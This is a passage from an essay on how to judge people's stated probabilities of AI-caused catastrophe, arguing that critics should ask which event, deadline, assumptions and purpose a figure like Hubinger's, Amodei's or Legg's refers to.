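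These are good excuses for an imprecise figure, but not for one that the speaker doesn't believe. Nadia's lack of practice may explain why she said 20 per cent if her credence is around 10 or 15, but not if she thought the risk was 1 per cent. If she only wanted to express fear, she could have used words that nobody would mistake for an estimate, as Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did when he wrote that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared".

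Speakers have less excuse for an unclear figure the more often they answer the question. A researcher who has never been on television deserves more patience than Dario Amodei, who has been giving figures since 2023 and has had plenty of time to prepare a clearer answer.

Interviewers share some of the responsibility. The BBC presenter who gave Hinton a probability and a deadline could first have asked him which outcomes he feared most.

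### What to ask before criticising a figure

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noticed that expert predictions were often too vague to check. Harford's example is the claim that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which neither defines a crisis nor sets a deadline. Tetlock's remedy was to make forecasters specify both. A critic of somebody's p(doom) should likewise ask which event the figure refers to and by when it would happen. Otherwise the critic might accuse Hubinger, who has given both 80 and 10 per cent, of contradicting himself.

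Whether a criticism is fair also depends on what the figure assumes. Suppose Nadia explains that 20 per cent is the risk of extinction by 2100 if companies carry on as they are. A critic who expects governments to step in might put the overall risk at 5 per cent without disagreeing with her. If she had meant the overall risk, the same critic could fairly ask why she expected governments to do so little.

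The critic should then ask whether the figure is Nadia's own view or reflects other people's opinions. If it is her own, she should give her reasons. If she mainly deferred to her colleagues, she should say whose views she used, and nobody should treat her 20 per cent as independent support for theirs.

Finally, the critic should ask what the speaker is using the figure for. If she chose it to plan a budget, the critic can reasonably ask whether the budget would change at 10 or 30 per cent, but her belief in the figure is irrelevant. If she is using it to persuade legislators to pass a law, she has to defend it as a probability, and coherence arguments apply in full. If it only expressed alarm, she should say so publicly and stop offering it as a reason for anything.

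Hubinger's post does fairly well by these standards. He named the event and the deadline, and made clear that he was giving his personal view. He didn't say whether he was assuming that AI companies would continue at their present pace. His critics looked up when he graduated, but they would have learned more by asking him about that assumption.

An imprecise answer can be easy to question in this way. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." His range is wide, but he named an event, a deadline and a condition, so people know what they would be disagreeing with. Amodei's 25 per cent sounds more precise, but it is harder to question because he didn't say which outcomes it covered.
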